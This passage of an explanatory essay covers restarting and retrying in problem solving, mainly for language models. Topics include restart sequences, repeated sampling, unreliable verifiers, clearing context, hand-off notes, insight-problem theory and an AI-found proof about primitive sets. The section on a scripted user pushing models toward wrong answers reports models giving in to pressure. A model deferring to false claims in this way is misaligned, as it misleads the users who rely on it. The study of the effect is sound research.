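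Restarts can fail on ordinary search problems too. *Counting-Based Search* tested several search methods on a set of puzzles, and randomised restarts made every method worse on one of them, the Market Split Problem. It also notes that restarts need some randomness or learning so that each run explores something different. People learn from earlier attempts, but their attempts aren't independent, so the formulas suit programs, and language models with a cleared context, better than they suit people.

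### When the distribution is unknown

A solver facing a new problem usually has no table of solving times. For this case, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed a universal sequence of run lengths:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The sequence is extended by repeating everything so far and then adding a number twice as large as the biggest one. The first 15 runs contain eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so the solver divides its time equally between short and long cut-offs, with 8 units for each length. One of the lengths is always within a factor of two of the best cut-off.

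In theory, this hedging adds only modestly to the running time. If L is the best expected time achievable with full knowledge of the distribution, the universal sequence takes an expected time of at most a constant times L · log L. The logarithm appears because the sequence divides its time among different run lengths, and it adds only one new length each time the longest run doubles. Without knowledge of the distribution, no strategy can guarantee a better bound, apart from the constant.

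The constant can still be noticeable. In the ten-minute example, the sequence takes about 219 minutes on average if its unit is one minute, because many of its runs are too short to succeed. With a unit of ten minutes, it takes about 41 minutes, close to the ideal 33. It therefore helps to know even roughly how long the shortest useful attempt is. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) notes that the sequence can also be slower than never restarting, for example when every attempt takes the same time.

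### Why four tries may be worth less than four

A language model that starts again with a cleared context makes a new random attempt, so the theory seems to apply directly. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.3, four tries give 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

But 0.3 is often an average over different problems. Suppose the model has a 0.6 chance per try of solving each problem in one half of the set and no chance of solving any in the other half. The average is still 0.3, but four tries solve 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%, of the first half and none of the second, which makes 49% overall. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that when success rates vary between problems, the simple formula with the average rate always overstates what more than one try can achieve.

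Each failure also lowers the chance that another identical try will succeed. After four failed tries, the chance that the problem belongs to the solvable half has dropped from 50% to 2.5%, so a fifth try has a 1.5% chance of success rather than the 30% the average rate would suggest. Each failure is therefore a stronger reason to change how the model frames the problem.

Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems that a model had failed 128 times out of 128, then let the same model try each one 128 more times. The model solved about 19.5% of them. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has a 28% chance of failing all 128 tries, so any collection of "unsolvable" problems is likely to include some that the model failed only by chance.

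### Measured curves

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) popularized repeated sampling, in which a model tries the same problem many times, as a way to get better results. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software faults in the SWE-bench Lite test with one try and 56% with 250. Five tries with this cheap model fixed more faults than one try with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost. But the small Pythia models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 tries at each.

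Averaged over many problems, the success rate in such experiments tends to approach its limit slowly, following a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why, since the chance that all k tries fail on any single problem should shrink exponentially with k. They confirmed that it does, using Pythia's results on 128 mathematics problems. The average improves slowly because some problems have tiny success rates, and these make up a growing share of the unsolved problems as the easier ones are solved. If the share of problems left unsolved shrinks as k^(−b) with b = 0.3, halving it takes about ten times as many tries.

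The curve can also flatten sooner. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 difficult mathematics problems.

| Number of tries | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

Runs 17 to 32 solved only four more problems. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. All the runs Epoch AI had on file, using models from several companies, solved 57% of the problems between them. The largest contribution came from ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model had. It was the only model able to search the web, so new information seems to have helped more than more tries did.

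Models have since become much stronger, but they still gain from extra tries. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of a harder set of 48 problems, and one run solved a problem that no model had solved before.

Handing the problem to a different model is only a partial fresh start, because models tend to fail in the same places. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of coding requests, each with 20 requests that build on one another. On the first attempt, no model completed 44 of the chains, and all ten completed 46. If the models had failed independently, each of these numbers would have been below one. When two models both failed on a chain, they first went wrong at the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. Much of this overlap occurs because some requests are harder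 than others, but it still limits how much a second model can help. Retrying did help, reducing the number of chains that no model had completed from 44 to 19 after eight attempts by each model.

### One long attempt or several short ones

With a fixed amount of computation, a model can make several independent attempts or one long attempt in which it finds and fixes its mistakes. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared these approaches using small models trained from scratch on two games whose answers are easy to check. One model learned from records of a complete search, including dead ends, and backtracked within a single attempt. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many separate attempts.

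With equal computation, separate attempts did better than backtracking on CountDown, a game of combining four numbers to reach a target, but worse on hard Sudoku. The researchers attribute this partly to the number of steps in a solution. A CountDown solution has three steps, so a fresh attempt takes little computation. A hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells, and a model that fills each one correctly 95% of the time would get the whole board right in about 4% of its attempts. A model that backtracks can fix a wrong cell and keep the rest.

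Another reason backtracking did badly on CountDown is that the model learned to search by imitating a program that solved only 57% of the puzzles. After further training with reinforcement learning, the model solved nearly 70%. The same training improved the other model's first attempts but made its attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

Studies of larger models usually compare independent attempts with a series in which each new attempt can see the earlier ones. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that independent attempts did better on competition mathematics and programming, in line with the advantage of voting over revision that Cheng and colleagues measured. Choosing among the serial answers in the same way as among the independent ones did not close the gap. The longer context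 did not explain it either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62% of programming problems with nothing extra in its context and 63% with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code. However, models that could see earlier solutions explored less. They thought for a much shorter time and wrote solutions more like the earlier ones, sometimes repeating them word for word.

Good feedback can help serial attempts catch up. They did so for two of the three models when Gu and colleagues showed the models every test their programs had failed, including tests that would normally be hidden. The comparison is also a little unfair to serial attempts. It gives both methods the same number of solutions, but serial attempts use less computation when the model thinks less about each solution.

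Studies that give both methods the same amount of computation disagree on whether one long attempt is better than several short ones. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that with 16,000 tokens, several short chains of thought were roughly 22% to 47% more accurate than one long chain. However, the long chains came from forcing the model to keep thinking, which is a poor use of the tokens. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found that serial reasoning did better than parallel voting in three families of open models. On the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, voting among many quick answers hardly helped because each step depends on earlier ones, but letting the model reason step by step helped a great deal.

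The most useful evidence on recent models comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten runs with a tenth of the tokens each, using six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An attempt counted as a success if any answer submitted during it was right.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs |
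|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 |

Ten short runs did better on average on every benchmark, and much better on the two sets of questions that need no tools. But they did better only when each run was long enough to make progress, which took a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and more than 9 million on FrontierMath. With fewer tokens, the runs were cut off too soon, like a nine-minute limit on a ten-minute problem.

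Part of the advantage may be that ten runs could use tokens that one long run left unused when it got stuck. The harness stopped a run when the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, and most unsuccessful long runs ended that way with tokens left over.

Splitting one long run into shorter attempts helped newer models less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did better with a single long run, though that test had only twelve problems, so the reversal could be chance. Following an older rule of thumb that favours many short attempts may therefore mean stopping a current model while it is still making progress.

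### Somebody has to recognise the right answer

Restart theory assumes that a program can detect when it has finished. A language model, however, can produce one right answer among a thousand wrong ones, and nobody may be able to tell which it is. Brown and colleagues tested a small Llama model on a set of mathematics problems. As the number of tries per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when a majority vote or a trained scoring model chose the answer, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

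Adding more tries to a vote doesn't help on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose 30% of a model's tries give the right answer and 40% make the same mistake. A vote among five tries could pick either answer, but a vote among a thousand will almost certainly pick the mistake. Bay and Yearick show that more samples make such errors more certain, and conclude that a few dozen are enough for a vote.

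A verifier removes this limit if it never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that checks formal proofs. Most verifiers are less reliable. If a verifier accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and the model keeps trying until it accepts something, the accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) · f).

With f = 0.05, a passing answer has a 90% chance of being correct when p is 0.3, but only a 17% chance when p is 0.01. Passing answers are therefore least reliable on the hard problems that need the most tries.

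Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested repeated tries on simple programming tasks. They let models try until a program passed the standard tests, then ran a much larger set of tests on it. Among the programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong, so some models could not match a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of tries was often below ten, even with no penalty for extra tries, and for the weakest models it could be zero.

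Using a better model doesn't remove the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that when a stronger model is wrong, its answer is more likely to pass a fixed set of checks. This is compatible with the earlier result because a stronger model is also wrong less often, so p rises along with f. Adding more language models as judges can make matters worse if they miss the same errors. Anyone moving a retry system to a new model should therefore measure f again before deciding how many tries to allow.

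## What to throw away and what to carry into the new attempt

The record of a failed attempt usually contains good work as well as the mistake. The mildest way to start again with a language model is to leave the whole record in the context and tell the model to begin afresh. A user can also ask the model to check its work, or can replace the record with a summary, cut it off at some point, or delete it entirely. The later options in this list remove more of the mistake, but also more of the good work.

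### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested these options on models that a scripted user had misled. Seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects. For each question, Shnaidman picked a wrong option in advance, and the user argued for it in three messages. The user first said it might be the answer, then claimed to be pretty sure, and finally called it definitely correct and told the model to answer accordingly. The model replied to each message. Shnaidman then applied a remedy and asked the question again.

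The main measure was how much of the pressure remained:

gap = P(wrong option after the remedy) − P(wrong option with no pressure).

A model counted as recovered on a test if its average gap was within 0.025 of zero and its accuracy was at most one percentage point below its score without pressure. It also had to be about as confident as before and give the right option about the same probability. With seven models and two tests, there were 14 model-test pairs.

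| Remedy | What the model could still read | Pairs that recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the model to reset and ignore the earlier preference | Everything | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | Everything | 2 |
| A system instruction tells the model to ignore unsupported claims | Everything | 2 |
| The user asks the model to verify the facts before answering | Everything | 3 |
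| A neutral summary replaces the history | The summary and the question | 11 |
| A restatement of the task replaces the history | The question, the options and a line excluding the user's claims | 12 |
| Truncation | The question and an instruction to reset | 14 |
| Deletion | The question | 14 |

Instructions alone often reduced the effect of pressure but rarely removed it completely. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong option a probability of 0.93 under pressure, 0.11 after an instruction to reset, and 0.10 with no pressure. On MMLU-Pro, the probabilities were 0.97, 0.34 and 0.08. Perhaps a model relies more on its context when it is less sure of the answer.

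People may respond better to such instructions. Gauselmann and Tempel's participants did better on the affected puzzles when told to forget the misleading words.

The lower half of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Deletion left exactly the prompt that Shnaidman used to measure the model without pressure, so a perfect score was certain. Truncation left almost the same prompt, because it removed every message about the wrong option. Shnaidman also wrote the neutral summary in advance and didn't mention the wrong option in it. A summary by the misled model might well have mentioned that option.

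Removing only part of the pressure left most of the gap in place. On five pairs with large gaps, the average gap was 0.46 with the full history, 0.41 without the strongest message, and 0.28 with only the mildest suggestion left. It fell to zero when that suggestion was removed too. The history also included the models' own replies, so the experiment can't separate the user's influence from a model's tendency to agree with itself.

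Good evidence can make deletion unnecessary. When Shnaidman kept the whole history but added trusted evidence for the right option, average accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after the instruction to reset. The evidence came from the tests' own reference answers, so a solver working on an unsolved problem can't expect the same benefit. But the result suggests that a confirmed fact can outweigh a lot of bad history.

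### Cutting at the wrong turn

Shnaidman knew which messages contained the mistake, but in an ordinary chain of thought somebody has to find it. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*. They collected 6,000 chains of thought on 1,500 hard mathematics problems from four open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. They split each chain into paragraphs and gave it to another model, GLM-4.7, together with the correct answer.

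GLM-4.7 looked for the start of a thinking trap, meaning the earliest false assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that severely restricted the reasoning after it. Small arithmetic slips did not count. GLM-4.7 also marked the later paragraphs in which the solver questioned the mistake, tried another method or checked a result but did not escape the trap. Two people reviewed 100 of these labels and agreed with 93%.

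GLM-4.7 found a trap in 89% of 484 wrong attempts, with the share ranging from 93% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. These high shares are not very surprising, because GLM-4.7 knew the right answer and was told to find exactly one trap, and almost any wrong solution has an earliest serious mistake. It is more useful to know that 44% of the traps came in the first fifth of the chain.

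Chen and colleagues then cut failed chains at different points, let the model continue from there, and counted how often it reached the right answer.

| Where they cut the chain | 4B model | 8B model | 20B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the trap | 13.9% | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| At a later attempt to question or check the work | 9.5% | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| At a random point | 4.7% | 7.3% | 4.3% |

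Removing the mistake worked better than giving the model another chance to notice it, but more than four in five of the best-placed restarts still failed. The comparison didn't include a full restart, which would also remove the trap. Since so many traps come early, cutting just before one often leaves little of the old attempt. Truncation avoids repeating the good part, but the study doesn't show that it leads to more right answers than starting from nothing.

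The detector is a 4-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained on 3,661 of the labelled chains. It reads an unfinished chain and predicts where the trap is and how likely the solver is to escape. After reading the first 20% of each chain, it ranked a trapped chain above an untrapped one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was less accurate at locating the trap. In chains that averaged 56 paragraphs, it picked the right paragraph for 29% of the traps it detected and came within three paragraphs for 55%.

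The system chooses among three responses according to the predicted chance of escape:

- At 60% or more, it leaves the chain alone.
- Between 10% and 60%, it cuts the chain before the trap and lets the model continue with its normal settings.
- At 10% or less, it makes the same cut but also raises the temperature, or adds a sentence in which the model resolves to rethink the problem from scratch.

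In one geometry problem, the model had assumed that the corners of a polygon all lay on one circle. The system cut the chain of reasoning just before that assumption. The model then worked out the shape without it and got the right answer.

Across five math and science tests, average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 69.1% for the 8B model and by less than two points for the 4B and 20B models. For the 120B model, it fell from 80.6% to 79.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model's early work is often nearly right, so cutting it is more likely to remove something useful. The detector also worked less well on the largest model, flagging traps in 56% of its test chains, compared with 99% for the smallest.

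The gains would probably be smaller against a stronger baseline. The researchers compared the new system, which used 31% more tokens, with the average of four ordinary attempts, and they did not try a majority vote.

Deciding when to leave a chain of reasoning alone mattered as much as deciding where to cut it. On four of the tests, the 20B model averaged 71.5% with no intervention, 73.9% with the full system, and 69.1% when the system restarted at every trap it detected.

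### Restating the task in a new conversation

A model can also go wrong because it answers before it has the whole task. Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, and then that he wants 60. The model may well answer three hours. If the user then says that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the right answer becomes five hours, but the old calculation is already in the context.

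In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on this problem and about 600 others, covering six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Each model got the full instructions in one message in some conversations, and at most one new piece of them per message in others. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instructions were spread over several messages. Information lost in splitting the instructions can't explain the drop, because models kept 95% of their original performance when they got the same pieces in a single list.

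Giving the instructions in pieces mainly made the models less reliable. The researchers ran every conversation ten times. A model's best runs were only about 16% worse, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could still do the tasks, but much depended on what they happened to guess early on. Restart theory favours a fresh attempt in this situation, where the same problem goes well on one run and badly on the next.

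Laban and colleagues also tried restating the information without leaving the old conversation.

| How the model got the instructions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces as a list, in a new conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One new piece per message, plus all the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
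| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The second and last rows end with the same information, but GPT-4o scores 14 points lower when the old conversation is kept, and GPT-4o-mini scores 18 points lower. In the 2026 conference version, Laban and colleagues explain that the final message also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. If anything, the scoring favoured the old conversation, because a model got credit for its best answer at any point.

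The researchers advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. This is sensible, but the experiment used the researchers' own lists. A list written by the confused model may include its guesses as well as the user's requirements, so it is worth checking against the original messages first.

Newer models still have the problem. Laban's team repeated the test on recent models, and the loss fell from 39% to 33%, with Python programming improving most, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured losses of 14 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19 for the much older GPT-4o.

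The loss isn't inevitable, though. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before they answer. At least one kept nearly all its accuracy when the question came in pieces, and with some search methods, consolidating the conversation eliminated the loss.

A drop in scores is harder to interpret in real conversations, because each question is different. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses threads of questions from real patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Some of that drop may be because the follow-up questions were harder.

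### Deleting less than everything

Li and colleagues also tested deleting only part of a conversation. They took finished conversations, kept all the user's messages, and replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but spoiled 195 of 1,329 right ones. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks where the model had to write commands for other software, but fell by 13 points on programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained code that the model still needed.

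These counts are a good reason to blank the replies only after a failure. The models originally got 69% of the tasks right. Blanking the replies in every conversation raises this to 75%, while blanking them only in the failed ones would raise it to 85%. Reaching 85% requires a reliable verifier to identify the failures, and some of the failed tasks might have succeeded on any second try.

It is hard to tell in advance which replies are harmful. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and blanked one reply at a time. On average, 32% of these changes helped, 58% made no difference and 11% hurt. The effect was almost unrelated to how close the reply was to the end of the conversation, so a rule like "keep only the latest messages" would miss many of the harmful ones.

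Summaries are a reasonable compromise in everyday chats. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced each earlier reply in real conversations with a one-sentence summary. A judge model, GPT-5, often rated the new answers as good as or better than those written with the full history. Deleting the whole history made answers clearly worse.

Huang and colleagues also found that 14% of GPT-5.2's replies carried over an error or an unwanted habit from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the model kept a setting that belonged to the old method. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies in 96 of the flagged cases with unrelated text of the same length, the judge found none of the original problems. This suggests that the content of the earlier replies caused the problems, not their length.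 But most of these chats were nothing like a long attempt at a hard problem, where a one-sentence summary could easily lose an important result.

### What belongs in a hand-off note

A hand-off note for a hard problem can keep selected results and leave out the surrounding reasoning. None of these studies compared complete notes with different contents, so the advice below combines their findings with judgement.

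The new attempt should start with the complete task in one place, which Laban and colleagues' lists directly support. The requirements should be copied from the original request, not rephrased by the stuck solver. This second recommendation is a judgement, but a safe one, because a rewording may include the solver's own guesses, like the gold-rush town in *CompAct-Bench*.

The next things to carry over are verified results, each with a way to repeat the check. Shnaidman's test with trusted evidence suggests that confirmed facts strongly influence the next answer. Carrying them over also protects finished work. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote programs whose requirements grew over eight messages. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the program lost some behaviour that had once been correct, and later messages rarely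 restored it. A list of working features with a test for each should make such losses easier to spot, though the study didn't test this.

Unverified beliefs are riskier to carry into a new attempt. Shnaidman mentioned the wrong option to the models in several ways, then gave the usual instruction to reset and counted how often they chose that option.

| What the model had read about the wrong option | How often it chose that option |
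|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| An earlier user claimed it, and the claim is not evidence | 15% |
| It is an unsupported or incorrect answer | 18% |
| Some people mention it | 28% |
| Three messages of pressure from the user | 41% |

A belief should therefore carry a label that gives its source and marks it as unchecked. But even with the best label here, the models were more likely to choose the wrong option, so it is better to leave out any belief the new attempt doesn't need. That usually includes the old attempt's leading theory.

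Failures are the hardest to decide on. If the note omits them, the next attempt may repeat them, as Gumaan's small models did when the harness deleted a failed action. But describing them in full can lead the next attempt into the same mistake, as Cheng and colleagues found even when the prompt labelled the earlier drafts as wrong. A reasonable compromise is to record what the solver did and what happened, and to omit the argument that made the idea attractive. A failure is worth recording only if the next solver would probably repeat it and lose significant time.

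The description should also be narrow. "Induction doesn't work" may rule out a good method because of one bad attempt, while "induction on the number of edges fails at the step from 4 to 5" rules out only what the solver tried. Both rules rest on judgement, as does the advice to save the full record in a separate file in case somebody needs a detail from it.

### Two notes on the same bug

Suppose the daily sales report of a London shop is £412 too low for 25 October 2026. An agent has spent an hour on the problem and blames the filter that removes duplicate orders. A bad note might read:

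> The report for 25 October is too low because the duplicate filter removes real orders. Late orders often come from returning customers, so the filter must be confusing them with earlier ones. I have rewritten the matching rule twice and am close to a fix. Most tests pass. The next step is to make the rule stricter.

A better note on the same hour of work would be:

> The owner described the task as "Each day's report must add up all paid orders from that day, London time." Checks confirmed that the report shows £8,140 but the orders add up to £8,552 (running check_total repeats this). They also showed that the report omits three orders, from 23:10, 23:25 and 23:48, and that the reports for 24 and 26 October are correct. The owner thinks the trouble began with the September update, but this has not been checked. Turning off the duplicate filter left the total at £8,140. The code is back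 to the original version, and all 31 tests pass.

The bad note states a theory as fact, includes the argument for it, and ends with a step that keeps the next solver on the same line of reasoning. "Close to a fix" is only a feeling, and "most tests pass" doesn't identify which ones fail. The note also omits the times of the missing orders, which are the best evidence available.

With the better note, a new solver can see that all the missing orders came after 11 p.m. and that only one day is wrong. London's clocks went back that morning, so the day lasted 25 hours. A program that starts at midnight and counts 24 hours will stop at 11 p.m. The next solver may still miss this connection, but nothing in the note points away from it.

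The line about the duplicate filter names the wrong idea, which may draw attention to it, but it also reports a test that makes the idea unlikely. I would keep the line if the test takes ten minutes to repeat and drop it if the test takes ten seconds. If the next attempt returns to the filter anyway, the third should start with only the task, the checked facts and the original code.

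## Changing how the problem is described

A good hand-off note leaves out the old theory, but the next solver still reads the same problem statement. If its wording led the first solver to a bad approach, it may well lead the next one to the same approach. The risk is greatest for a language model, because the problem statement is most of the information it has after a restart.

In one puzzle, two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Each domino covers two neighbouring squares. Someone who keeps laying dominoes can start over for weeks, because every layout fails and no single failure shows why. Counting the squares of each colour gives a short answer. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers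 one of each, so no layout can work. A solver who thinks in terms of layouts has no reason to count the colours, even though they were visible from the start.

### Constraints and chunks

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson developed this idea into a theory of impasses called representational change theory. Earlier theorists had described problem solving as a search through possible states of a problem. Ohlsson added that the search depends on how the solver represents the problem. According to *Search and insight processes in card sorting games*, the theory assumes that perception groups the parts of a problem into chunks and that prior knowledge leads people to impose unstated constraints on the goal.

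In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (1999), Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues proposed that people escape an impasse by dropping a constraint they had needlessly assumed or by breaking a chunk into its parts. They tested this with matchstick arithmetic, in which the solver corrects a false equation in Roman numerals by moving one match.

| False equation | Corrected equation | What the solver has to change |
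|---|---|---|
| IV = III + III | VI = III + III | A number, by moving the separate match in IV |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | A number, by taking the X apart to make a V |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | A sign as well as a number |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | The form of the whole equation |

To solve the matchstick equation I = II + II, the solver takes the upright match from the plus sign, leaving a minus, and adds it to the first II, which gives I = III − II. People resist this move because school arithmetic taught them to change the numbers and leave the signs alone. The problem doesn't state that constraint, and they have to relax it to find the solution.

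Solving the matchstick equation XI = III + III requires breaking up a chunk. The X is two crossed matches, and sliding one of them to make a V turns XI into VI. But people see X as a single symbol, whereas they easily see IV as an I next to a V. *The modulating role of sources of difficulty in interactive matchstick algebra* calls X a tight chunk and IV a loose one, and ranks the plus and equals signs between them in tightness.

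The theory predicts that a problem is harder when its solution breaks a stronger constraint or a tighter chunk. *Relaxing learned constraints through cathodal tDCS on the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* describes problems like IV = III + III as the easiest of the four types and those like I = II + II as intermediate. The theory also implies that the last row is harder than the third, because its solution changes the form of the whole equation, not just one sign.

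The rival account is progress monitoring, which Ormerod and MacGregor used to explain the nine-dot problem. On that view, solvers stay with a kind of move as long as it seems to bring them closer to the goal. This doesn't easily explain why IV is easier than XI in the first two rows of the table. In both rows, one move changes only the number on the left and makes the equation true, so both moves achieve the same progress. Both accounts are probably partly right. A lack of progress can explain why someone starts looking for a new kind of move, while the way they see the problem affects which moves they can find.

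### Pólya's moves

Neither account does much to help a solver find a better description. Pólya's *How to Solve It* is more practical because it contains techniques that anyone can try on purpose.

| Move | What the solver does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Tries a small or extreme case | To count the diagonals of a polygon with n sides, count them for 4, 5 and 6 sides, which gives 2, 5 and 9. |
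| Generalise | Solves a wider problem that includes this one | To add 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … + 1/9900, find the sum of the first n terms, which is n/(n + 1). |
| Work backwards | Starts from the goal and asks what must come just before it | To get 6 litres with jars of 9 and 4, pour 3 out of a full 9, so the 4 must already hold 1, and 9 − 4 − 4 = 1. |
| Change the unknown | Looks for a different quantity that gives the answer | To find the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, find the chance that nobody does. |
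| Find an auxiliary problem | Solves an easier problem whose result will help | To find the longest diagonal of a box, first find the diagonal of its floor. |

The list gives no way to tell which move suits a given problem. Specialising is usually a good first choice because it takes little effort and a small case sometimes shows that the claim is false.

### A different opening on primitive sets

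GPT-5.4 Pro's proof about primitive sets is a recent case in which the first move seems to have mattered a great deal. Erdős's score for a primitive set A is

f(A) = Σ 1 / (a · log a),

where the sum runs over the members a of the set. The conjecture was that if every member is at least x, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that vanishes as x grows. The best earlier bound, by Lichtman, was about 1.399. The model proved a bound of 1 plus a constant divided by log x.

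*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with divisibility chains, sequences such as 1, 2, 6, 12 in which each number divides the next. A primitive set A can contain at most one number from any chain, because for any two numbers in a chain, one divides the other. Suppose a random process generates chains and passes through each number n with probability h(n). The average number of members of A in a chain is the sum of h(a) over all a in A, so this sum can't be more than 1. If h(n) is very close to 1/(n · log n) for large n, the score can't be much more than 1 either. This turns a question about every possible primitive set into the task of designing one good random process.

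Much of the earlier work had used such a process without describing it that way. That process always divides a number by its largest prime factor, so from 12 it goes to 4, then 2, then 1. Tao's blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026) explains that the process increasingly favours numbers whose largest prime factor is smaller than expected. Using the process directly gives a bound of only about 1.78.

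The new process divides n by q with probability Λ(q) / log n. Here Λ(q), the von Mangoldt function, equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. From 12, the process goes to 4 with probability 44%, and to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each. The probabilities always add to 1 because the logarithms of a number's prime factors, counted with repetition, add to the logarithm of the number. A matching process runs upwards from 1 and passes through each large n with probability very close to 1/(n · log n), and the argument depends on this estimate.

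Mathematicians have disagreed about which opening move the earlier workers shared. Physics World blamed Erdős's use of probability, though the finished paper also uses many probabilities. heise online's *Creative solution* quotes Tao as saying that they had begun by transferring the problem to a continuous setting. In the discussion on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196*, another commenter objected that Erdős's original argument wasn't continuous. Tao then described the difference another way, saying that earlier methods had kept track of a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new one used all its prime factors.

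Lichtman's reply in the same discussion suggests that the experts had already seen part of what was missing. His 2022 proof of the related conjecture had also used the second-largest prime factor, and he had long wanted to extend the method to the k largest prime factors. But his way of describing the problem led to a complicated optimisation problem in k dimensions, and he lacked a description that made it manageable.

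Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on this problem ten more times, asking it not to search the internet, and eight of the runs produced a proof. Almost all of them built a random chain, although none highlighted the exact process from the first proof. Nobody had told the model to avoid the experts' usual approach, so its own usual approach to such a problem was apparently better than theirs.

These runs also show how similar fresh attempts from the same description can be. Together they took more than eight hours, and if the approach the model used most often had been a bad one, most of that time would have been spent repeating it. The result also doesn't show how often a model's first idea is better than the experts'. heise online reports that Tao warned of survivor bias, because people run models on Erdős's problems thousands of times and mostly report the successes.

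The new description also helped Alexeev and colleagues prove a second conjecture from 1966, about long divisibility chains, and find a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem. AI contributed to both proofs, but people supplied the chain and suggested two of the key lemmas for the shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem.

### Thirty-one explorations

*Claude's Cycles*, in which Knuth records how Claude approached a problem, shows in more detail how a model can move between descriptions. The task was to divide the arrows between m³ points into three closed tours that each visit every point.

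| Explorations | How Claude described the problem | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | At every point, choose which tour gets which arrow | Simple formulas failed, and trying every combination was too slow |
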